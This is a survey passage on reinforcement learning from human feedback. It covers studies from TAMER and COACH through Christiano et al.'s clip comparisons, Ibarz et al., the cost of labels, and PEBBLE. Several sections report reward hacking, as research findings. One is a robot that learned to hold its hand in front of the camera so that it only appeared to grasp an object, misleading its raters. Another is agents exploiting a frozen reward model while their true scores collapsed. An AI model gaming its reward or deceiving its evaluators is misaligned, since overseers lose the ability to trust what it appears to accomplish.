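This simulated teacher is easier to learn from than a person, because its labels always refer to the last action and its mistakes are independent of one another. A person who misunderstands a situation may make the same mistake every time, and each repetition would raise the probability that Advise assigns to the wrong action. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), later work validated Advise with human trainers.

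### Agents that act worse when feedback drops

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) looked for ways to get more feedback from human trainers. University students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. The researchers saved copies of each agent during training and tested them afterwards over 20 games.

In the first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching an agent, while 30 believed they were criticising a recording. The researchers suspected that people who knew they were teaching would stop giving feedback once the agent played reasonably well, and end up with a worse agent. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. In a statistical comparison, the absence of a difference was more than four times as probable as a difference for both measures.

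The second experiment was based on the idea that misbehaviour attracts attention. It had 79 students in three groups:

- For 19 students, the agent always made the move with the highest predicted rating.
- For 30 students, the agent chose worse moves when the trainer's recent feedback became less frequent.
- For another 30, the agent also made bad moves, but their timing depended on the feedback of a matched student in the second group.

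The third group was there to separate the effect of bad moves in general from the effect of bad moves made in response to the trainer.

The agents reacted quickly to a drop in feedback. The algorithm kept a running average of feedback frequency in which each earlier move counted for a fifth as much as the one after it. If a trainer had rated every move and then skipped one, the measured frequency fell from 1 to 0.2, and a second skipped move lowered it to 0.04. The agent then chose at random among five moves, ranging from the highest predicted rating to the lowest, and was more likely to choose a worse move when the frequency was low.

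In the full sample, feedback frequency didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the agents that had made deliberately bad moves during training ended up playing significantly worse. Every agent made its best moves in the final tests, so the lower scores showed that these agents had learned less.

Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had regularly cleared more than 10 lines. They reasoned that a trainer won't notice an agent playing badly on purpose if it plays badly anyway. Among these trainers, the 10 whose agents responded to them gave more feedback than the 16 whose agents always played their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The paper's claim that acting worse increases feedback rests on this comparison, which is weak evidence because the trainers were selected by how well their agents ended up playing. Even in this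 subset, the agents that received more feedback didn't play better.

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why extra ratings might not have helped. Ratings of bad moves teach the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, but to play well it has to tell the best move from the second best. The trainers may also have become frustrated and rated less carefully. To separate these explanations, the researchers proposed relabelling the recorded moves with one fixed rating rule. If the difference between the groups remained, the cause would be the choice of moves, and if it disappeared, the cause would be the quality of the ratings.

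The wording of the instructions seems to have affected the feedback rate more easily than the agents' behaviour did. Students in the first experiment were instructed to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, while those in the second were instructed to press it if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. Students with nearly identical agents gave less feedback under the second wording.

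### Displays that keep trainers engaged

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues changed what the trainer saw without altering the agent's moves. The study extended their smaller 2013 paper. People trained Tetris agents over the internet with TAMER for as long as they liked within a week, and 51 of them provided usable data. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move.

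The uncertainty score was a weighted average of the distances between the current situation and the three most similar ones the trainer had already rated. Any rating, sensible or not, lowered the score for similar situations.

| Display | Feedback compared with the control group | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

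Both displays significantly increased the amount of feedback. The uncertainty display drew by far the most, yet its agents had the lowest average score. The differences in playing strength weren't statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24 against the control group), so the data don't establish the paper's claim that showing performance improved the agents. They do show that a large increase in feedback brought no visible benefit.

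The total number of ratings is also misleading here. The group that saw lines cleared trained its agents for 5.7 times more moves than the control group but gave only 1.7 times more feedback. It therefore gave less than half as much feedback per move, even though its agents were the best on average. Good agents also survive longer, so the trainer watches more moves that need no comment.

Much of the extra feedback came too late to improve play. All of the improvement happened in the first 600 moves or so, but some trainers who saw the uncertainty chart were still giving feedback after 6,000. The trainers who saw the chart also rated a wider range of board positions than the other groups did.

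Li and colleagues suspected that these trainers sometimes pressed a key just to bring the bar down. To test whether this could explain the low scores, they added random ratings to some of the unrated moves in the control group's recorded sessions and retrained the agents. When 25% of those moves received random ratings, the agents played about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. Careless extra ratings could therefore have caused the low scores, but this test doesn't show that the trainers actually gave them.

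### Agents that slow down for the trainer

People may also give little feedback because the agent moves too fast. The Deep COACH researchers slowed down all of Minecraft for this reason. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) slowed the agent down only when its next action was uncertain.

Sixty people on Mechanical Turk taught a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". They could reward it, punish it, or do nothing. After each action, the learning algorithm updated the probability of each task the trainer might have in mind, and the dog then did what the most probable task required. The algorithm also treated a lack of feedback as evidence, which matters because human teachers gave no feedback 30% of the time on average in an earlier study that Peng and colleagues cite.

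The time between actions depended on the entropy H, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible actions:

H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

Here P(a) is the probability that action a is the best one, given the feedback so far. With the settings from the study, the number of seconds between actions was

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + exp(−10(H − 0.5)))

If one action is almost certainly right, H is near 0 and the dog acts about every 0.5 seconds. If two actions are equally likely to be right, H is 0.69 and the dog waits 1.8 seconds. The formula uses uncertainty about the action, not the task. In a long hallway, the dog can move quickly even when every room is equally likely to be the trainer's goal, as long as every candidate task requires the dog to leave the hallway in the same direction.

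In a preliminary study, Peng and colleagues tested dogs that acted at constant speeds. Slower dogs took more time to learn a task but needed fewer actions, and they received more explicit feedback (rewards and punishments). In the main study, the researchers compared the adaptive dog with one that acted every 0.5 seconds and one that acted every 2 seconds.

The share of tasks that people taught successfully didn't differ significantly between the three speeds. The adaptive dog needed significantly fewer actions than the fast dog, without taking significantly longer. It took less time than the slow dog and about as many actions. The adaptive dog received about as much explicit feedback in total as the fast dog, but over fewer actions. Trainers gave it explicit feedback more often when it moved slowly.

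Of the human studies, this one most clearly shows faster learning alongside a higher rate of feedback per action. The feedback may also have been more accurate, since trainers had longer to think. One participant found training less stressful when the dog slowed down and left time to decide. The dog also slowed down at the moments when the algorithm could learn the most from feedback. The study didn't include a dog that slowed down at random moments, so we can't tell how much the timing contributed.

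Another comparison suggests that the number of labels wasn't the main reason. Some participants learned in the tutorial that the dog's behaviour would depend on its confidence. They gave significantly more explicit feedback than participants who trained the same adaptive dog without this explanation, but their dogs did about equally well in accuracy, time and number of actions.

Participants didn't always enjoy the more efficient training. Of those who had a preference, 73% preferred a constant speed, mostly because it made the dog easier to predict or control. Fatigue limits how many labels people are willing to give, so a method that needs fewer actions but annoys its trainers might lose some of its advantage in longer sessions.

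### A rating for every step

A system can collect feedback continuously by filming people instead of waiting for them to press a key. In their 2020 study of facial expressions, Li and colleagues filmed visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam as the visitors trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some of the 561 participants that their facial expressions would help train the agent, but only key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult. Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the key presses from the recordings, and found in a simulation that an agent could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for people who believed that their faces counted, since they tended to exaggerate their expressions. Labels collected this way are still guesses about what the person would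 have pressed.

In *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer continuously rates the agent between −1 and 1 while it plays, so every decision gets a rating. The algorithm converts these ratings into rewards and combines them with the task's own infrequent reward. As *Pref-GUIDE* explains, the algorithm also trains a reward model on the stored ratings, and this model takes over when the trainer leaves.

This is a much higher feedback rate than Deep TAMER's, but consecutive ratings are far from independent. If a trainer holds the value at 0.4 for three seconds while the agent makes 10 decisions per second, the algorithm records 30 labels from a single judgement. Some of the labels may also be out of date, because the value stays the same until the trainer notices a change and reacts. A continuous scale does show how strongly the trainer approves, and it removes the need to interpret silence, at least while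 the trainer is paying attention.

The reward model addresses fatigue more directly, since the trainer can stop after a short session. But GUIDE's developers note that people's criteria often change during training, and the model can't follow changes that would have happened after the trainer left. GUIDE also differs from older methods in the frequency of the ratings, their scale, and the use of the task's own reward, among other things, so comparing it with those methods can't show how much the higher frequency contributes by itself.

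### Asking only when learning stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method designed to query the teacher as little as possible. SPARQ tracks a measure of progress, such as the agent's average reward or its distance from the goal. It queries the teacher when progress worsens by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. After each query it has to wait before making another, and it stops querying once it has used up a fixed budget.

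SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a table. The paper calls the teacher a "human oracle" but describes no human participants, so the teacher was apparently a program. It answered with corrective actions, which the arm then carried out.

| When the system asks for help | Success rate | Share of the budget used | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
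| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| SPARQ's rule | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ matched the success rate of constant querying with about half as many queries, but querying at random did just as well with slightly fewer. About half of the constant queries were therefore unnecessary, but the experiment gives no evidence that SPARQ is better than chance at finding the useful ones.

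The task was probably too easy to settle the question. The agent observes the cube's position on the table and outputs the position the arm should move to, so it mostly has to learn to copy its input. The system that queried the teacher at every step needed only 1.33 queries per success, so its episodes lasted little more than one step on average. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute the good result of random querying to the simplicity of the task, and they leave tests with many random seeds and on real robots to future work. Because the arm carries out the teacher's answers and the paper reports no separate tests with the teacher switched off, some of the successes may be due to the teacher rather than the agent.

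They still see an advantage in SPARQ's steadier query rate, because sudden bursts of questions could tire a human operator. That is plausible given how trainers behaved in the earlier studies, but testing it would require a teacher who can get tired.

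## Comparing video clips while the agent keeps training

TAMER and COACH agents learn from ratings of what the trainer has just watched, so a person has to watch most of the training. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, people instead compared short video clips while the agent kept playing and training. The method needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task.

### Three processes that don't wait for each other

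The system runs three processes in parallel:

- The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
- A server cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
- A supervised-learning algorithm fits the reward model to the choices people have made so far.

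These processes run asynchronously, so none of them pauses for another to finish. When labels run short, the rewards become less accurate, but the agent and the reward model make as many updates as before. Raters, however, sometimes had to wait for clips. Their instructions were to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out.

The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and for Atari they also played the game for five minutes. Each question showed two clips of 1 to 2 seconds. The raters picked the one in which better things happened, or answered "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

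Clip length affects how much the reward model learns from a given amount of human time. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, whereas for longer clips the answering time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which answering time was still proportional to length. In tests on the simulated robots, single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many labels as earlier researchers who had asked people to compare whole runs, but used less than ten times as much human time.

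A neural network can easily memorise a few hundred or a few thousand labels, so the system trains an ensemble, normally of three reward models. Each learns from its own random sample of the labels, and the agent's reward is the average of their rescaled predictions. The algorithm also sets aside about 37% of the labels to check each model on choices it hasn't seen, and penalises large weights more strongly if the model does much worse on those than on its training labels. All the models allow for a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

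For Atari, the reward model trained on about one label for every 10 agent steps. Over 50 million steps, it used about 5,500 labels a total of 5 million times, or about 900 times each on average. Unlike Deep TAMER, the system kept only the latest 3,000 labels in its feedback replay buffer, so that new labels would still have enough weight in training as the total grew.

### A label rate that declines

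The system asks many questions early in training and fewer later. After T frames of training, the feedback rate is roughly proportional to

c / (T + c)

where c is 2 million for the simulated robots and 5 million for Atari. In an Atari game, the rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million.

Christiano and colleagues also collected some labels before the agent started to learn. A quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks, and the first 500 on Atari, showed clips from an untrained policy. These early labels are especially valuable because a poor reward model at the start could teach the agent bad habits that it never loses. Later labels keep the reward model up to date as the agent's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues didn't compare this declining rate of labelling with a constant one. With real people they could only approximate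 it, because contractors worked at uneven rates.

### Results on robots and Atari games

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and on seven Atari games. The agents never saw the true reward or the game's score. For comparison, other agents learned from a simulated teacher or directly from the true reward.

On the robot tasks, people answered 700 questions, and the simulated teacher answered 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on every task. With 1,400, they did slightly better than agents that learned from the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a true reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as effective as simulated ones and equally effective, but they were clearly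 better when a four-legged robot had to walk. For that task, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

Atari was harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game mostly did as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. Their results were often close to those with 3,300 simulated labels. Agents with 3,300 simulated labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, and improved a lot in Breakout and Space Invaders without matching it. (One sentence of the paper gives 350 to 1,400 simulated labels for Atari, but the results it discusses use 3,300 and 5,500.)

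In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the game's own score. An agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points it could learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the agent with human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were less useful because people made mistakes, differed in their standards, and worked at uneven rates. If someone answers a thousand questions in one sitting, the clips may all come from a short stretch of the agent's training, leaving its behavior over the next few hours unlabeled. The researchers attribute the hopping robot's irregular progress to one contractor's departure from the usual schedule. This suggests that the timing of labels matters even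 when the total stays the same. However, each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five, so the irregular progress may have had nothing to do with the schedule.

People judged very little of what the agents did. In Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. This fits the paper's claim of less than 1%, though the abstract of the conference version by Christiano and colleagues gives a figure of about 0.1%.

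### A backflip in under an hour

The method is most useful for tasks that have no score. The researchers taught the hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips amount to 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of those 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

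Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback for all these behaviours themselves. They knew exactly what they wanted and how the system worked, so an ordinary user might need to make more comparisons.

People making quick judgements can also repeat the same mistake. OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced this behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

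### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether feedback has to continue during training. They compared agents that received labels throughout training with agents that received them only at the beginning, when the policy was still untrained. The robot agents had 700 labels in both cases. The Atari agents with early labels apparently had 5,000 instead of 5,500, a difference too small to explain much. The labels came from a simulated teacher that made no mistakes and answered immediately, so label quality and feedback delay were also equal.

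The agents with only early labels did poorly. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same long rally. An untrained Pong agent misses the ball most of the time and rarely scores, so a reward model trained on clips of its play can learn that missing is bad but has little chance to learn that scoring is good. Such a model predicts high reward for an endless rally, and an agent trained on it learns to play that way. The model's predictions may have been accurate for the clips it learned from, but those clips showed only part of the task.

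The experiment is good evidence that labels on the agent's later behaviour help more than extra labels on its first attempts. But it compares only two extremes, so it doesn't show how often new labels are needed. Five rounds of labelling might have worked as well as a continual stream. An untrained Atari agent also has much more to learn than a language model that can already write good answers, so early labels could stay useful for longer in language-model training.

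### Reusing a finished reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether a reward model is still reliable after it has received all its labels. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from comparisons in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The reward model trained on the labels between rounds and stayed fixed during them.

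This agent was off-policy, unlike those of 2017, and learned repeatedly from up to a million stored steps. The replay buffer stored no rewards. Instead, the current reward model scored each batch of past experience when the algorithm drew it, so the agent never learned from outdated scores. After each round, the reward model processed 100,000 labelled pairs, counting repeats. That came to 50 million in total, so each of the 6,800 labels was used more than 7,000 times on average.

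For the test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each of nine games, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although its rewards were good from the first step, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The agent found behaviours that the reward model overrated, and as it optimised for them, the predicted reward rose while the game's score collapsed, a failure called overoptimisation.

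The early-only test left open whether the labels failed because they showed only incompetent play. These reward models had learned from labels covering an entire successful run, and they still failed when used to train a new agent. The new agent could try things the old one had never done, and nobody was labeling them as bad. When people keep labeling, they see such a trick once it becomes common in the agent's play, and their answers lower its reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. With continued labeling, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes, but the drop was temporary.

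The method seems to work even when labels don't arrive within seconds. In the runs with human raters, people labelled new clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds (1.2 million steps), for a total of about 40 labelling sessions over the whole run.

Human raters taught the agent about as well as the simulated teacher in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes, but when the researchers added mistakes to the simulated labels at similar rates, performance suffered seriously only in Montezuma's Revenge. Raters also followed their own idea of good play. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and in Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which made the agent passive. Delay may also have contributed, because the simulated teacher gave labels after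 every round and people only after every twelfth, but no experiment tested the simulated teacher with the same delay.

### Halving the number of labels

Ibarz and colleagues varied the number of labels more systematically than the 2017 experiments did. Their full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and 6,300 during training, at a rate that declined by the Atari formula above. By that formula, about 1,800 of the 6,300 labels arrive in the first 5 million steps and only about 250 in the last 5 million. The other schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, and their rates declined in the same way. At 750 labels an hour, the full schedule takes a person about nine hours and the shortest one an hour and a half.

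The table shows average game scores with simulated labels and no expert recordings, next to the corresponding scores from 2017.

| Game | Ibarz and colleagues, 3,400 labels | Same, 6,800 labels | Christiano and colleagues, 3,300 labels | Same, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
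| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

Doubling the number of labels in the 2018 experiments raised the score in three games and lowered it in two. With only three runs per setting, some of these differences are probably noise. The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm often mattered more than the number of labels. The 2017 algorithm scored 0 in Enduro with either number of labels, while the other scored at least 1,400, and in Beamrider it was far ahead.

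More labels also can't help an agent that never does anything worth praising. Without recordings of expert play, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, however many labels they had. When they had recordings, their scores rose with the number of labels, as they did in Hero and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with recordings and 1,133 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no recordings. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that recordings typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score, including the time spent making the recordings.

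These schedules change the feedback rate and the total number of labels in the same proportion, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Collecting half as many labels at the same rate would have left the second part of training without feedback, and the results might have been closer to those with frozen reward models.

### When is a label worth saving?

Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as feedback. They rented a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card for about $700 a month. An Atari run took about a day, so it cost roughly $25. They estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of labour, or about $36 at the US minimum wage.

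By these figures a run costs $61. Halving the number of labels would save $18, or 30%, and even eliminating them would cut the cost only by a factor of 2.4. The reasoning is sound if the figures are right, but the figures are favourable to the method. Five hours for 5,000 labels means 3.6 seconds per label, near the fast end of the observed range. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, the same work takes 6.7 hours and costs $48.

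The $36 also covers only the time people spend answering. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) criticises the method for needing thousands of labels through constant human supervision during training. Calling the supervision constant is an exaggeration, since labelling every six hours was enough in the 2018 experiments. But somebody has to be available throughout a day-long run, and an employer may have to pay for some of the waiting.

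The computing figure leaves out even more, since it covers only one successful run. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a programmer's attempt to rebuild the 2017 system, which took eight months and about $850 of computing. Much of this went into finding bugs and repeating runs, because settings that had worked once failed in two out of three repeats. A simulated teacher can supply the labels for most of these tests, so development adds more to the computing bill than to the labour bill. This strengthens the argument for diminishing returns, at least for researchers still building a system.

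The argument depends most on the assumption that anyone can judge the behaviour in a few seconds. This holds for Pong but not for a legal brief. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a project might need several opinions per question. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train and grade AI systems, says its average pay is $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, one such comparison costs more than an entire Atari run did in 2017, including computing.

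GDPval tests finished models and doesn't supply training labels, and its tasks are unusually long. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes to compare two answers from language models, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. *CAPE* (2025) assumes $5 to $15, but a high figure helps its case for a method that doesn't need such comparisons.

| Kind of comparison | Cost per label | Cost of 5,000 labels |
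|---|---|---|
| Atari clips (Christiano and colleagues) | $0.007 | $36 |
| Language-model answers (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | $0.10–0.70 | $500–3,500 |
| Language-model answers, assumed price (*CAPE*) | $5–15 | $25,000–75,000 |
| Professional work, one hour at $86 | $86 | $430,000 |

Computing has become more expensive too, because language models are much larger than Atari agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the computing cost of RLHF training for a 70-billion-parameter model at about $9,600, in an illustrative calculation rather than a real run. With 5,000 labels, labour would cost as much as computing if each label cost $1.92, which an expert on $86 an hour earns in 80 seconds. The 2017 conclusion still holds if each answer takes much less time than that, but labour makes up most of the cost if answers take much longer.

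Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labour already costs more than computing across the industry. They found that the 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies were 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year. This ratio is probably too high, because it counts all the revenue of those companies but only the final training runs of those models, leaving out failed experiments and the cost of building data centres.

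They also give the example of SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Training it took $360 of computing and 600 expert annotations, which they value at $100 each, or $60,000 in total. These annotations were not comparisons. The price is a guess, but not an implausible one. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, OpenAI paid specialists $100 an hour to write answers that took about two hours each.

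Developers can avoid some of this expense by having another model judge the answers. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of generating and labelling a pair of answers this way at one to two cents, close to the price of a human label on an Atari clip. When only an expert can judge the answers, label efficiency is worth far more than it was in 2017. In the example with $430,000 of labour and $9,600 of computing, a method that needed 3% fewer labels would save more than the entire cost of computing.

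## Updating the rewards on past experience: PEBBLE and later methods

When labels are expensive, it helps to learn more from the ones already collected. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents on-policy because the reward model kept changing, and on-policy training discards old experience along with its outdated rewards. But an on-policy agent needs many more environment steps than an off-policy one, and people have to keep judging it for as long as its behaviour keeps changing. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) instead trained simulated robots off-policy and updated the stored rewards whenever the reward model changed.

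### How old rewards mislead the agent

Each entry in a replay buffer records a state, the action the agent took, the reward, and the next state. PEBBLE's learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), uses these entries to train a critic, a network that estimates the total discounted reward to expect after an action. Leaving aside a small bonus that SAC gives for varied behaviour, each entry supplies this target for the critic:

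target = reward + γ × value of the next state

Suppose the reward model assigned a step a reward of 0.2 when the agent took it, and assigns the same step 0.7 now that people have answered more questions. With γ = 0.99 and a next state worth 1, the stored reward gives a target of 0.2 + 0.99 = 1.19, while the current reward model would give 0.7 + 0.99 = 1.69.

The critic cannot distinguish rewards that came from different versions of the reward model. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the next state has a value of 1. If half of the stored rewards for similar steps are 0.2 and the other half are 0.7, the critic's estimate settles near 0.45 + 0.99 = 1.44, which is wrong under both versions. The errors also build up, because the value of the next state is estimated from stored rewards too. If every reward in a long run is 0.5 too low, the estimated values can be 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 too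 low.

If all rewards were too low by the same amount, the agent would still choose the right actions. In practice the errors are uneven, so an agent may avoid a good action only because it last tried that action when the reward model had seen very few labels.

After every update of the reward model, PEBBLE relabels the whole replay buffer, replacing the old predicted rewards with the new model's predictions. This takes no human effort, and the rest of each entry is still valid because the physics of the robot and its surroundings hasn't changed. Deep COACH couldn't update its buffer this way because its stored ratings came directly from a person, not from a model that could recompute them.

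The Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues had already used a similar idea, scoring each batch when they drew it, which gives the same targets. Relabelling the whole buffer at once can take much less computation, though. If an agent makes one update per step with batches of 1,024 entries, scoring each batch means scoring about 20 million entries in 20,000 steps. After 400,000 steps, the buffer holds only 400,000 entries to relabel.

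### Exploring before the first question

An untrained robot mostly twitches on the floor, and a person who compares two clips of twitching can't teach it much. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this phase the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

exploration reward = ln(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer)

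The reward is 0.69 if that neighbour is 2 units away and −2.3 if it is 0.1 units away. The agent learns to visit many different states, so the first questions show a wider range of behaviour. Its exploratory steps stay in the buffer, and once people have answered the first questions, relabelling gives those steps rewards for the actual task.

Lee and colleagues then repeat a cycle:

1. The algorithm picks M pairs of clips from past experience, and the teacher chooses the better clip in each pair. By default, it picks pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%.
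2. It trains an ensemble of three reward models on all the labels so far.
3. It relabels the replay buffer.
4. The agent acts and learns for K steps, and then the next session of questions begins.

On the locomotion tasks, K was 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. With a budget of 1,400 labels, M was 140 for two of the robots, so the teacher answered all the questions in ten sessions over 200,000 steps. For a four-legged robot, M was 70 and there were twenty sessions.

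The feedback rate is M / K labels per step. A new behaviour may have to wait up to K steps before anyone can judge it. Doubling both settings leaves the rate and the total number of labels unchanged, but can double this wait.

With 140 labels per session and a session every 20,000 steps, PEBBLE collects 7 labels per 1,000 steps, while the Atari agents of 2017 received about 0.1. A person compares two 50-step clips for each label, so the clips in one session add up to 14,000 steps, or 70% of what the agent does between sessions. The total number of labels stays low because the agent needs so few steps to learn.

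### Results with a simulated teacher

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks: a running cheetah, a walking two-legged robot and a walking four-legged one. As in the 2017 experiments, the simulated teacher made no mistakes. PEBBLE had budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 labels. For comparison, they rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and gave it 1,400 or 2,100 labels.

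With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The on-policy method did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. The comparison is fair because each method is measured against its own learning algorithm.

Besides using past experience differently from the on-policy method, PEBBLE explored before the first question and chose its questions by a different rule. Adding exploration to the on-policy method improved its performance on both walking tasks, so exploration accounts for some of the gap.

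An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gives better evidence for relabelling. On the four-legged robot with 1,400 labels, relabelling improved the results considerably, and adding exploration then sped up learning and improved the final behaviour. All versions used the same number of labels, so relabelling improved label efficiency as well as environment sample efficiency. But the ablation covered only one task, and exploration may matter less elsewhere. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, left out the exploration phase when they ran PEBBLE on robot-arm tasks because it hadn't helped much there. They suggest that random novelty is less useful when a robot has to reach a particular object and then do something with it.

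PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a window or a drawer. These tasks needed far more labels, with budgets from 2,500 to 50,000 and one label for every 37.5 steps. At 5 seconds per answer, 2,500 labels take a person three and a half hours and 50,000 take 69 hours. A program can supply that many labels, but a person probably wouldn't do so to teach a robot a single task.

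### Fifty questions for a backflip

People taught some behaviours with very few labels. In Lee and colleagues' demonstrations, 50 queries were enough to teach a cart to swing a pole or a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and 200 were enough to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Each clip lasted one second, and no behaviour took more than an hour of human time.

Human feedback can be better than a reward formula. With the two-legged robot, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, while another agent learned to walk on both legs after 200 human answers.

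The backflip took 900 comparisons in 2017 and 50 with PEBBLE, an apparent 18-fold saving. The paper's authors served as the human trainers in the PEBBLE experiments, and they judged the results from videos instead of a score. Researchers also trained the 2017 backflip themselves, so the saving may well be real, but it doesn't show how many comparisons an ordinary user would need.

### Teachers who make mistakes

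A teacher that always picks the better clip is unrealistic, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with six kinds of simulated teacher.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | Picks by Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs more often on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time, however easy the choice |
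| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour |
| Indifferent | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The skipping and indifferent teachers become stricter as the agent improves. Suppose the agent currently earns 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, or an average of 25 points per 50-step clip. The skipping teacher refuses to choose if both clips earn less than a tenth of that average, or 2.5 points. If the agent later earns 900 points per episode, the limit rises to 4.5.

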